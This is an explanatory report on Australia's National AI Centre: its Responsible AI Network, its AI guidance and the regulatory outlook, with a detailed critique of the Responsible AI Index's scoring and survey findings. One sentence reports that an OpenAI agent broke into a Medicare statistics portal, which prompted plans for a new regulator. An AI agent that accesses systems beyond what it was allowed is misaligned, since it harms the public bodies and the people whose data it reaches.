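# Australia's National AI Centre on responsible AI in business: the Responsible AI Network, the Responsible AI Index and the AI Impact Navigator

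## The National AI Centre and its Responsible AI Network

The National AI Centre (NAIC), part of the Australian Government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, helps organisations adopt artificial intelligence. It publishes guidance and templates, runs events and brings in outside experts. Businesses are not required to follow its advice. Much of that advice concerns responsible AI, which roughly means AI that is safe and fair, and that someone in the organisation is accountable for.

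The NAIC's work on responsible AI in business includes a network, a survey and a self-assessment guide. The Responsible AI Network, which began in 2023, connects companies with expert organisations they can consult, called knowledge partners. The Responsible AI Index is a survey of which responsible AI practices organisations have in place. The research firm Fifth Quadrant runs it, with the NAIC as sponsor, and gives each organisation a score out of 100. Companies can use the AI Impact Navigator, a guide from October 2024, to rate the effects of their own AI on people, the environment and the economy.

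The National AI Centre says it was founded in 2021, though one of its slide decks gives 2022. CSIRO, the national science agency, hosted it until 1 July 2024, when it moved to the Department. The Network's early documents are therefore under CSIRO's name and the later ones under the Department's.

### From ethics principles to essential practices

The oldest part of the guidance is Australia's AI Ethics Principles of 2019. Under the eight principles, AI should benefit people, society and the environment, respect human rights and autonomy, treat people fairly, protect their privacy and data, and work reliably and safely. People should also be able to find out when AI significantly affects them (transparency and explainability) and to challenge what it does to them (contestability), and someone should be accountable for the results. The principles set out aims but do not specify how to achieve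 them.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which came out on 5 September of that year, was an attempt to supply the method. It set out ten voluntary guardrails, or areas of good practice. In the version that Worrall (2025), the NAIC's responsible AI lead, gave in a talk, they ask an organisation to do the following:

1. Set up an accountability process, with the skills to run it and a plan for complying with regulation.
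2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test systems, and monitor them once they are in use.
5. Keep meaningful human oversight.
6. Tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the use or its outcome.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
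9. Keep records that let third parties check compliance.
10. Engage stakeholders, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The Standard was the government's main guidance for about a year. In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six essential practices and extended the audience from organisations that deploy AI to include those that develop it. The six practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. A short version, *Foundations*, is for smaller organisations and those starting out, and a longer one is for governance and technical staff.

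The Department of Industry, Science and Resources at first wrote that the new guidance "evolves" the Standard, while the law firm Allens told its clients in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) that the guidance "updates (and replaces)" it. By December 2026 the Department also treated the Standard as replaced. It had marked the Standard as "no longer in use" and pointed readers to the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*, the heading under which the guidance now appears.

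An organisation that built its policies on the ten guardrails needs to change little. The longer version of the *Guidance for AI adoption* includes all of the Standard's practices, and an appendix maps the guardrails to the six new practices. Several guardrails (accountability, risk, testing, human oversight) clearly correspond to one of the six. Others, such as record-keeping, do not appear in the six titles, but the appendix shows where they fit. The guardrails also still matter to readers of the Index, because the NAIC used the Index's 2024 results to track how far businesses had put the Standard into practice.

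### What is voluntary and what is binding

When the government released the Standard, it expected compulsory rules to follow. In a ministerial statement carried by the science news service Scimex in September 2024, it said the Standard gave businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails" for high-risk uses. It was also consulting on options that included an Australian AI Act. New voluntary guidance came out a year later. The law firm White & Case, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, found the timing "somewhat surprising" and thought it put the status of the mandatory guardrails in question.

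The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan*, published in December 2025, kept existing law, most of it written without any particular technology in mind, as the foundation for regulating AI. Each regulator would handle AI harms in its own field, and the government would add targeted laws where it found a need. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and advise ministers and regulators. For ordinary business use, the Plan relied on "voluntary measures and shared guidance", with the six essential practices as the base for new tools. Information Age later reported, in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, that the government had dumped its plans for a dedicated AI Act.

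The guidance is voluntary, but a business that uses AI badly may still face legal consequences. The NAIC's longer guidance lists harms and the general laws that may apply to each. If an AI system is not secure enough, these include directors' duties, privacy law and negligence. If a system gives customers misleading statements, the Australian Consumer Law may apply. A company doesn't break any rule just by following none of the six practices, but it may find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

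In 2026 the government turned back towards binding rules, mostly for different companies. In his 15 July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese (2026) announced "clear, consistent and mandatory" Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. He said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk. Neely (2026) reports in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the first proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier AI, the most advanced models.

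The plans grew in November, after an inquiry into a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. The proposals target model developers and data centre operators, not businesses such as a retailer that buys a chatbot.

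One new duty does apply to ordinary businesses. From 10 December 2026, any organisation under the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy whether it uses software to make decisions that could significantly affect someone, or to play a substantial part in making them. Neely notes, citing the privacy regulator's guidance, that the duty still applies when a person reviews the output. To write that statement, a company has to know which of its systems take part in such decisions, so the inventory that the NAIC has long recommended as good practice becomes hard to do without for these systems.

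### The Network and its partners

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched the Responsible AI Network with the NAIC on 16 March 2023, eighteen months before the Standard existed. According to the launch release from CSIRO (2023), the network was needed because companies had told the NAIC that data quality, privacy and security were among their main difficulties with AI, and that many struggled to navigate international standards. Stela Solar, then the NAIC's director, expected this last problem to get worse, and told Brookes in *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve* that a "wave of standards" was about to catch the commercial sector by surprise. Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry* gave her prediction some support, reporting 17 published AI standards and 26 more in preparation.

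The Network organised its advice under six pillars: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. It later added a seventh, design. Nine knowledge partners joined at the launch, and all nine were still listed in May 2026, along with a tenth, the Governance Institute of Australia. The contributions below are based on the National AI Centre's descriptions on the Network's page.

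| Knowledge partner | Kind of body | What it contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) | Technology industry association | Promotes responsible practice through its member companies |
| Australian Industry Group | Employer association | Helps established and emerging industries improve their practice |
| Tech Council of Australia | Technology industry association | Brings the technology sector together around responsible AI principles |
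| Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA) | Policy think tank with members | Argues for responsible use of AI in economic development |
| CSIRO's Data61 | Government research organisation | Digital research with business and government |
| Gradient Institute | Non-profit research organisation | Ways to build ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems |
| Human Technology Institute, University of Technology Sydney (UTS) | University institute | AI skills, tools and policy advice |
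| The Ethics Centre | Non-profit ethics organisation | Ethical leadership and public discussion |
| Standards Australia | National standards body | Access to responsible AI standards for businesses of all kinds |
| Governance Institute of Australia (joined after the launch) | Professional body | Corporate governance, risk management and accountability |

Three of the ten partners represent companies, and none represents consumers or workers. Brookes pointed this out on the eve of the launch and also reported the explanation that the Network would focus on businesses first and was looking for more partners. It has since added only one, an association for governance professionals, so consumers and workers still have no representative.

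The Human Technology Institute joined the Network with a reservation about the voluntary approach. In UTS's *HTI joins Responsible AI Network as knowledge partner*, the institute welcomed the Network as an important step but said that good outcomes need "much more than aspirational ethical principles". Its co-director Nicholas Davis asked for practical tools inside companies and for laws that the state enforces vigorously. The Network could supply the tools, but Solar went no further on rules than suggesting that it might one day develop a voluntary code. The government's 2024 Standard came closest to being such a code.

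### What a business gets from it

At the launch, the NAIC invited businesses to join a "community of practice", a group that shares methods and experience, and aimed to bring each member to a base level of responsible AI. Much of the material has never required membership. The Design Institute of Australia (DIA) pointed design studios to free resources on the NAIC's website, including a catalogue of responsible AI patterns. By 2026 the Network's page offered recorded webinars with the partners, an events calendar, a Governance Institute white paper on AI ethics and governance, and a Fifth Quadrant tool that lets an organisation compare its practices with others'. It also listed *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, which collects practices and resources for acting on the eight principles and is most useful to companies that have committed to a principle such as fairness but don't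 know how to apply it.

The most developed work by a partner is the *Guidance for AI Adoption*. According to Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*, the NAIC engaged the institute in July 2025, and together they wrote the six essential practices, templates for a company's AI policy and its register of AI systems, and a screening tool for finding risky systems. Some of the templates grew out of earlier work with charities. The report describes a direct engagement by the NAIC and does not mention the Network, so it is evidence of what a partner can do but only weak evidence of what the Network does.

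The screening idea shows the level at which the guidance works. The longer version has a list of questions under six headings, and each "yes" points to higher risk. In shortened form:

- **Technical architecture:** Is the system's working opaque to its developer, its users or the people it affects? Could it generate harmful content?
- **Purpose:** Does it produce a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone, and would the harm be hard to contest?
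- **Context:** Does it affect children or others with extra legal protection? Does it operate in a public space?
- **Data:** Does it use personal or sensitive information? Is the data unrepresentative, or likely to cause unwanted bias?
- **Autonomy:** Does it act or decide without meaningful human oversight?
- **System design:** Could people easily put it to uses beyond the intended one?

The guidance contrasts a system that suggests when to reorder stock with one that ranks job applicants for interview. The ranking tool gets a "yes" for purpose, because a job is at stake, and for data. It probably also gets a "yes" for opacity, and for autonomy if nobody looks at the applicants it ranks last. The stock system might also get a "yes" for autonomy if the company lets it place orders unsupervised, but the guidance treats it as lower risk because the worst likely results are a late delivery or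 a badly sized order. Managers can use the list to see where to look, but it has no points or cut-off, so they still have to judge how bad a failure would be and for whom.

The Gradient Institute reports that business.gov.au, the government's website for businesses, has adopted the framework as its official advice on AI, and that TAFE, the public vocational college system, uses it in teaching. The institute also counts more than 27,000 "interactions" with its AI guidance materials in 2025. It is reporting on its own work, and its figures don't measure how many companies changed anything, since an interaction may be no more than a page view.

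### Whether the Network is still active

The Network was clearly active in June 2025, when Worrall closed her talk by asking the audience to join it and its community of practice. Its page was still online in May 2026 and listed all ten partners, but the latest dated items there were the 2025 edition of the Index and an "AI Week" in November 2025.

In May 2026 the NAIC opened ai.gov.au, the online platform promised in the National AI Plan. In his opening post, *A new front door for AI in Australia*, the centre's executive director, Hickin (2026), thanked the Safe AI Adoption Model consortium but did not mention the Network. The account of its work that the centre published on the site in June does not mention the Network either. In August Hickin (2026), in *Partnering to do Good Things with AI*, announced a partnership with the organisation Good Things Australia, also outside the Network.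 Individual partners have continued to work on responsible AI. For example, CEDA's *Australia's AI blueprint to build trust and drive innovation* explained the six essential practices to businesses in 2026.

Most likely, the Network still exists in name but ai.gov.au has taken over most of its purpose. The evidence is thin, because a programme can be active without appearing in its host's blog posts. A business that wants expert help now would do better to start with ai.gov.au, or approach a suitable partner directly, than to wait for something from the Network itself.

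It is harder still to establish how much the Network achieved. CSIRO's launch release set no target to measure it against, and the Network's page does not give the number of member businesses or link to an evaluation. There is therefore no way to tell whether companies that joined the Network manage their AI better than companies that did not.

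## How the Responsible AI Index scores an organisation

The Responsible AI Index is the closest the NAIC comes to measuring how businesses manage their AI. It scores an organisation using a questionnaire in which one manager reports which of 45 practices are in place and which are planned.

### Who makes the Index

Catriona Wallace, then chief executive of Ethical AI Advisory, came up with the idea for the Responsible AI Index and developed it with Fifth Quadrant. They still own it together. Her company and Gradient Institute launched the first edition in 2021, with sponsorship from the insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra. IAG and the toll-road operator Transurban sponsored the second. That edition has 2022 in its title because the fieldwork took place late that year, but Fifth Quadrant dates it to 2023, when it was due for launch. The NAIC sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions.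 In September 2026 the Index's home page, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025*, still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

In March 2023, before the government sponsored the Index, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources briefed its minister on it. *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023) called the Index a chance to "benchmark the success of our policies" and named the new Responsible AI Network as one of them. The Department therefore now pays for an index that it intended to use to assess its own work. There is no sign that this has inflated the results (the average fell by a point between the two editions it sponsored), but the funding is relevant when a minister quotes them.

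### Who answers the survey

For the 2025 edition, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people from a specialist online panel of business people between 2 April and 5 May 2025, using a 15-minute questionnaire. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), all of them had significant influence over AI strategy in an organisation with at least 20 employees. The largest groups were chief information or technology officers (20%) and general managers or directors (18%). Most of the organisations already used AI, and the other 16% were introducing it.

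This leaves out every business with fewer than 20 staff, which is most businesses in Australia. A six-person accounting practice whose staff paste client files into a chatbot is not counted. It also leaves out businesses that have no AI, even if they intend to get some. The second edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022*, did include businesses that intended to use AI, and 11% of its sample had not started but meant to within 12 months.

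Large organisations make up far more of the sample than of the economy. About a quarter of the 2025 respondents worked for organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Fifth Quadrant also runs the SME AI Pulse, a monthly survey of small and medium businesses, and weights those answers by industry, state and number of employees, according to the National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights*. The 2025 Index report mentions no weighting. Its average of 43 is therefore an average over these 418 organisations, and is unlikely to match the average for all Australian businesses in the surveyed size range that use AI.

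The bigger limitation is that one person answers for the whole organisation, and Fifth Quadrant reports no check on the answers. The people who run a company's AI strategy have some reason to rate it generously, and they may not know what every team does. The chief information officer of a company with 5,000 employees may not know whether the recruitment team ever tested its screening software, or may be unaware of a review that the legal team carried out. A "yes" can also mean that a practice covers all of a company's AI systems or just one.

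Official statements have sometimes dropped this caveat. When the 2024 edition came out, Husic said in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78% of businesses believed they were implementing AI safely and responsibly, but that "in only 29 per cent of cases was this correct". Both figures come from the same survey of managers, and nobody visited the companies to check the answers. The figures show only that the managers' general confidence doesn't match the practices they reported.

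### From 45 practices to one number

The practices are fairly concrete: setting up an AI risk committee, say, or telling customers when content is AI-generated. Fifth Quadrant sorts them into five dimensions of unequal length. A practice in place earns 2 points, a planned one earns 1, and anything else earns 0. Fifth Quadrant then rescales each dimension to a maximum of 20, so that the five add up to 100:

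**Dimension score = 20 × (2 × practices in place + practices planned) ÷ (2 × practices in the dimension)**

A hypothetical freight company with 150 staff uses AI to plan routes and answer customers. It has 14 practices in place and plans 12 more.

| Dimension | Practices on the list | In place | Planned | Points earned | Score out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability and oversight | 13 | 4 | 3 | 11 of 26 | 8.5 |
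| Safety and resilience | 11 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 22 | 9.1 |
| Fairness | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 14 | 5.7 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 of 16 | 12.5 |
| Explainability and contestability | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 12 | 8.3 |
| **Total** | **45** | **14** | **12** | **40 of 90** | **44.1** |

An organisation's total score places it in one of four maturity segments: Emerging (0 to 24), Developing (25 to 49), Implementing (50 to 69) or Leading (70 and above). The freight company is in the Developing segment, as are about half of the organisations surveyed.

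A real company can't repeat this calculation exactly using the 2025 report, because it lists the practices under the ten guardrails without showing which dimension each one belongs to. The 2024 report groups them by dimension, but its list is shorter.

### Half credit for plans

The freight company gets only 31.1 of its 44.1 points for things it has done, and the other 13 for things it plans to do. If its managers also planned to adopt the 19 practices they have so far ignored, the score would rise to 65.6 and the company would move into the Implementing segment without any change in how it handles its AI.

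A company that plans all 45 practices but has carried out none of them gets 10 out of 20 in every dimension. Its total of 50 places it in the Implementing segment, which Fifth Quadrant describes as having "solid frameworks and growing AI maturity". A company whose finished work is worth 40 points (about 18 practices, if they are spread evenly) can reach the top segment, with 70 points, by planning everything else.

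Actual respondents are less extreme, but their plans still affect which segment they fall into. Organisations in the Implementing segment have 18 or 19 practices in place on average. Each is worth about 2.2 points on average, so together they account for roughly 41 points of the segment's mean score of 57. Without credit for plans, the typical Implementing organisation would be in the Developing segment. In the Leading segment, the same estimate gives 72 points out of 81, so most of those organisations qualify largely because of practices they already have in place.

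There is a decent case for giving some credit. A company that is still introducing AI can't have monitored the results of a system that isn't running yet, and a score of zero would put it level with a company that has never thought about monitoring. An index meant to encourage businesses also has some reason to credit preparation.

But half credit for a plan makes sense only if companies carry out a good share of their plans, and the Index's own figures are not encouraging. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), an average of 19% of organisations said they planned to introduce each of the 12 accountability practices on that year's list within the next 12 months. By the next survey, just over 12 months later, the share of organisations with each practice in place had risen by an average of 2 percentage points. The share training the people who develop and deploy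 AI had fallen from 29% to 24%, although 20% had planned to introduce this training.

This test is rough because the Index doesn't follow the same companies from year to year, and newcomers to AI may have pulled the 2025 figures down. Still, if most companies with plans had carried them out, the figures should have shown a rise of roughly 10 points or more. This evidence suggests that a plan is worth much less than half of a finished practice.

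### Equal weight for each dimension

Every dimension counts for 20 points, so a practice adds more to the score when its dimension contains fewer practices. One explainability practice adds 3.33 points, and one accountability practice adds 1.54. Under the 2024 grouping, a company gets more than twice as many points for writing material that explains how its AI reaches decisions as for naming the people responsible for using AI responsibly. A manager who only wanted a higher score would have reason to start with the explanations, though it is hard to see why they should count for more.

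The alternative, counting all 45 practices equally, has the opposite problem. Accountability would then make up 29% of the score and explainability 13%, only because the list has more accountability practices. Better weights would need evidence about which practices prevent the most harm, and the Index reports contain none. The choice barely matters for a company with a fairly even record, since the freight company would score 44.4 instead of 44.1 under an equal count. It matters more when the record is uneven. A company with all 13 accountability practices and nothing else scores 20 (Emerging), but would score 29 (Developing) under an equal count.

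A more serious problem, whichever weights are used, is that a high score in one dimension can make up for a zero in another. A lender that follows every listed practice except the seven on fairness scores 80 and is rated Leading, even though unfair treatment may be the main risk to its customers. The mobile industry association GSMA avoids this in its *RAI Maturity Assessment Tool*, which allows a company to claim a level in any area only if it meets all the criteria for that level and the levels below it. However, a company that misses a single criterion for a level gets no credit for meeting the others at that level.

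The Index's published rules also have no "not applicable" option. About two thirds of the surveyed organisations use AI systems from outside vendors, and a company that has bought a chatbot may be unable to trace the data its vendor trained it on. It gets 0 for that practice, the same as a developer that could have traced the data but didn't. So a low score can mean careless management or the use of simple, bought-in AI to which many of the listed practices don't apply.

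### Comparing one edition with another

The average score was about 62 in the first two editions and 44 in 2024. It fell because Fifth Quadrant changed what it was measuring, and Fifth Quadrant warned in the 2024 report that most of the data could not be compared with earlier years.

Under the old method, three quarters of the score came from managers' ratings of their own organisation, from 0 to 10, on 16 statements such as having a leadership team "clearly accountable for the impact of AI systems". The other quarter came from how many of 13 actions the organisation had taken. Fifth Quadrant included this count to correct for managers who rated their organisations too highly, but a quarter of the score was too little to correct much. A company that gave itself 10 on every statement but had taken no action would have scored 75, while one that had taken all 13 actions but gave itself 5 throughout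 would have scored 62.5. The 2024 method removed self-ratings from the score, which was a clear improvement, even though it gave credit for plans.

The same segment name can mean different scores in different reports. "Developing" meant a score of 65 to 79 in 2022, the second-highest of four bands, but since 2024 it has meant 25 to 49, the second-lowest.

The scoring rules stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and Fifth Quadrant treats the two scores as comparable, but the list of practices grew from 38 to 45 to match the guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The additions included applying cybersecurity frameworks made for AI and keeping structured records of AI use. Each dimension gained one or two practices, so each old practice now counts for slightly less. If the old practices all stayed in their dimensions, a company that had all 38 in place in 2024 and adopted none of the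 new ones would have dropped from 100 to 83.6, even though its practices hadn't changed. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff, which tend to score lower, also rose from 18% to 23% of the sample. Either change could explain the one-point fall in the average, to 43, so the sensible reading is that there was no measurable change in responsible AI practice.

### The Self-Assessment Tool

Any organisation can get its own score from the Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool, an online version of the Index. Fifth Quadrant developed the tool for the 2025 edition, with sponsorship from the NAIC. For the first edition, Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* had already directed readers to a self-assessment tool on Fifth Quadrant's website, so Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* (2025) slightly overstates the new tool's novelty in presenting it as Australia's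 first national resource of its kind.

The user answers questions about the organisation's practices. Judging by the results Fifth Quadrant has published, the questions cover which practices the organisation has in place, which it plans, whether it has an AI strategy, and how it rates its own ability to use AI responsibly. The organisation then gets a score and a tailored report. According to *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, a page on the government's business website, the tool also compares the organisation with others of its size and industry and suggests what to improve next.

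Nearly 250 organisations had completed the tool's assessment by the time of Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, with an average score of 44. Fifth Quadrant argues that two samples within a point of each other make 44 "a fair reading of the national picture". But the two samples look quite different. Among the tool's users, 31% were Emerging and 21% Leading, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. The users also chose to take part, so they are probably more interested in the subject than most organisations. Two unrepresentative samples can have the same average by chance, so the agreement adds little support for treating 44 as the national figure.

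For a single company, the total is the least useful part of the result. It can learn more by recalculating the total with its plans scored as zero, which would give the freight company about 31. It can then look at the dimension scores, because a company with a total in the fifties may have done almost nothing in one dimension. Whether that matters depends on what its AI does. A low fairness score is a much greater concern for a company that uses AI to screen job applicants than for one that uses it to forecast demand for pallets.

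The comparison with peers is less reliable when the peer group is small. The 2025 survey included only 28 construction companies and 39 in transport and logistics. Even if those 28 were a random sample, a percentage based on them could easily be off by 19 points either way. If the tool's benchmarks come from that survey, a construction company that scores a few points above its industry can conclude very little from the difference.

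The answers also improve if more than one person gives them. Someone from legal or risk can fill in the tool separately from the head of technology, and each can support every "yes" with a document or test result. Where their answers differ, the practice probably exists only on paper or in one department. If the company keeps its answers and repeats the assessment a year later, it can count how many of the practices it had listed as planned are now in place.

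## What the Index found about AI governance in Australian organisations

Fifth Quadrant surveyed organisations for the latest Responsible AI Index in April and May 2025. More recent data has to come from narrower sources, such as the online self-assessment tool. The adoption rates in Fifth Quadrant's 2025 report imply that organisations had an average of 14 out of 45 practices in place, and none of the 45 was in place at as many as half of them.

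### Whether governance improved

The 2025 results differ little from those in Fifth Quadrant's 2024 report.

| | 2024 (413 organisations) | 2025 (418 organisations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 44 | 43 |
| Emerging (0–24) | 66 (16%) | 70 (17%) |
| Developing (25–49) | 199 (48%) | 201 (48%) |
| Implementing (50–69) | 115 (28%) | 97 (23%) |
| Leading (70–100) | 33 (8%) | 50 (12%) |
| All scoring 50 or more | 148 (36%) | 147 (35%) |
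| Average adoption of the 38 practices on both lists | 31.5% | 31.9% |

The figure in the last row rose by less than half a percentage point. It is the best single measure of change because it excludes the seven practices that Fifth Quadrant added in 2025 and does not count plans.

A few individual practices changed. The share of organisations using tools to reduce bias rose from 28% to 39%, and the share with an AI risk or governance committee rose from 26% to 33%. The share telling employees and customers about their use of AI fell from 46% to 41%. Across 38 practices, chance alone would produce about two changes that pass a standard significance test, and only the rise in the use of tools to reduce bias clearly stands out from what chance would produce.

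The Leading segment grew, but the Implementing segment shrank by about as much, so the share of organisations scoring 50 or more stayed where it was. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) presents it as encouraging that more organisations are "advancing to the leading stage". But Fifth Quadrant doesn't follow the same organisations from year to year, so nobody knows whether any of them advanced.

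Chance could also explain the rise in Leading organisations. The standard test assumes that both samples are random and that the true share stayed the same, at the 10% found in the two samples together:

**z = (50/418 − 33/413) ÷ √[0.0999 × 0.9001 × (1/418 + 1/413)] = 0.0397 ÷ 0.0208 ≈ 1.9**

The rise falls just short of 1.96, the threshold for the usual 5% test. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would turn up about once in 18 tries. This would be weak evidence of a real rise if the samples were random, but they came from a commercial panel, which adds uncertainty that the formula ignores. There were also four segments that could have moved, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a difference this large by chance.

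Leading organisations had 32 or 33 practices in place on average in 2025, up from 28 in 2024. But the list of practices had also grown, and the share they had carried out fell from 74% to 72%.

### What organisations do and what they neglect

Organisations describe their AI more often than they check it or put someone in charge of it.

| Practice | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping comprehensive documentation of AI development | 49% | 49% |
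| Writing material that explains the AI's inputs and decisions | 39% | 42% |
| Giving people clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 27% | 25% |
| Adopting oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% | 23% |
| Checking vendors' claims about performance | 18% | 21% |

Many organisations lacked the two least common practices even though they used the kinds of AI those practices cover. In 2025, 37% used AI agents, which can act with some autonomy. Even if every organisation with the special oversight measures used agents, more than a third of agent users had no such measures. Similarly, 67% used systems from outside vendors, but fewer than a third of these can have checked the vendor's claims. In the Leading segment, only half had done so.

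The 49% for documentation is probably too high. Fifth Quadrant asked about records of data sources, model architecture and training procedures, which a company would normally have only for AI it had built or commissioned. In the survey, 34% of organisations developed AI themselves and 18% commissioned it. Either nearly all of these organisations kept comprehensive records, or some managers answered yes about software that a vendor had built.

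Having AI standards or guidelines is also a weak indicator of how much an organisation does in practice. In the 2025 survey, 94% of organisations said they had them, and a third named the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Even in the Emerging segment, 81% said they had them, although those organisations had carried out only four or five responsible AI practices on average.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, has evidence that doesn't depend on managers' survey answers. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, and 624 ways they were using or developing AI in December 2023. ASIC read their policies and procedures and met with 12 of the firms, but it did not test the outcomes of individual AI uses.

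It found that only 12 of the 23 had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and only 10 had written anything about telling consumers when AI was involved. None appeared to have specific arrangements for people to contest what an AI system did, though some pointed to their ordinary complaints process. In the Index, 36% of organisations reported a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. The two results cover different firms and dates, so they don't contradict each other. But financial firms have more compliance staff than most businesses, so they are unlikely to be far behind. Some of the 36% may have counted a general complaints line.

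ASIC's review also suggests why so few companies check their vendors. One firm told ASIC that vendors were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature" because of intellectual property. That firm could not identify the technique behind every one of its own models. Another firm managed more thorough checks by requiring suppliers to show proof of independent validation and then testing each model itself before use.

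In the later results from the self-assessment tool, Fifth Quadrant found that engaging business leaders on responsible AI was the most common practice, at 53%, compared with 28% in the survey. The weakest dimension was fairness, whereas in the survey it was accountability. People who seek out such a tool have probably already raised the subject with their leaders, so these differences need not mean that practice has changed since 2025. Oversight of autonomous systems was rare in both groups (17% of the tool's users and 23% of survey respondents), which makes this the safest finding about what Australian organisations neglect.

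### Large and small organisations

Scores rise with organisation size, though not steeply. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees averaged 40 in 2025, and those with 1,000 or more averaged 47. The largest organisations had an average of 16 practices in place, compared with 13 for the smallest. The difference is clearer at the top of the scale, where 21% of the largest organisations were Leading, compared with 9% of the smallest. Still, more than half of the largest organisations scored below 50.

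Part of the 7-point difference may come from which practices are on the list. Fifth Quadrant suggests that some may be more relevant to larger organisations. A firm of 40 people, for example, may have little use for an AI governance committee if its owner approves every new system.

Experience could explain another part. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years averaged 54, against 42 for the rest, and 35% of the largest organisations had that much experience, compared with 12% of the smallest. If experience is worth 12 points at every size, it accounts for about 3 of the 7 points. However, this link is unstable, since in 2024 organisations with four to seven years of AI use averaged 39, lower than those with less than one year (46).

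Differences between industries are even less reliable. Retail and hospitality trailed in 2024, but a year later Fifth Quadrant listed retail among the leading industries. Each edition surveyed about 50 organisations from that sector, so the shift more likely reflects a different sample than a real change in the industry.

The SME AI Pulse is the best source on businesses with fewer than 20 staff, which the Index leaves out. The National AI Centre reported that 43% of small and medium businesses had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of those using it checked its output before it affected customers. Far fewer were open with customers about using AI or had a process for raising concerns.

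Checking AI output is a sensible, low-cost first safeguard for a small business, but fewer than half may actually do it. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* gives the survey statement as "We/We will check AI results before they affect customers/clients", so a business that only intends to check can also select it.

### The confidence–implementation gap

Fifth Quadrant's most quoted result is the confidence–implementation gap, which compares how managers rate their organisation with what they report it has done. The gap is the share of organisations that rate themselves 8 or more out of 10 in an area, minus the share that have carried out a practice chosen to represent that area. It was largest for human oversight, where 58% were highly confident and 23% had carried out the chosen practice, a difference of 35 percentage points.

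The size of a gap depends heavily on which practice is compared with the rating. For human oversight, Fifth Quadrant chose measures for self-learning or autonomous systems, which a company with simpler AI may not need. The rating was about whether people can control the system or step in when it goes wrong. Another practice on the list, a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions, fits this better. Since 37% of organisations had it, using it would make the gap 21 points.

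| Area and share highly confident | Fifth Quadrant's choice | Gap | Another practice on the list | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight, 58% | Measures for autonomous systems, 23% | 35 | Human intervention in critical decisions, 37% | 21 |
| Contestability, 57% | Recourse for people who are harmed, 30% | 27 | Formal process to challenge decisions, 36% | 21 |
| Risk management, 51% | Impact assessments, 30% | 21 | Safety risk assessments, 33% | 18 |
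| Record-keeping, 52% | Documentation of AI development, 49% | 3 | Structured records of AI use, 32% | 20 |

With the alternative practices, the gap is smaller for oversight but larger for record-keeping, and it is roughly 20 points in all four areas. So the gap is probably real, but ranking the areas by its size means little.

Two of the published gaps also don't match the figures behind them. For testing and monitoring, the report gives a gap of 33 points, but average confidence of 55% minus average implementation of about 33% is 22. Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool to drive productivity* (2025), a press release, repeats the error with all three numbers side by side. Someone appears to have entered the implementation share as the gap. For data governance, the report gives 25 points, but the underlying figures give 29. With both corrected,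 testing and monitoring is no longer among the largest gaps.

The gap probably understates the problem. If 58% of organisations are highly confident about human oversight and only 37% have a way for people to intervene, at least 21% are highly confident without having one. The share is higher if some organisations that have one are not highly confident. These estimates rely on managers answering accurately.

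On the other hand, the choice of 8 as the cut-off affects every gap. When Fifth Quadrant asked managers to rate their overall capability to build responsible AI, the average was 7.4, but only 24% gave a 9 or 10. With a cut-off of 9, many of the gaps might shrink or disappear. Nobody has established that managers who give an 8 are claiming to have any particular practice in place.

Managers can also mean different things when they say that people oversee their AI. Most firms in ASIC's review said that most of their models had a "human in the loop". For some, this meant that a person made the decision with the model's output as one input. For others, it meant that people only looked at exceptions or tested the model from time to time.

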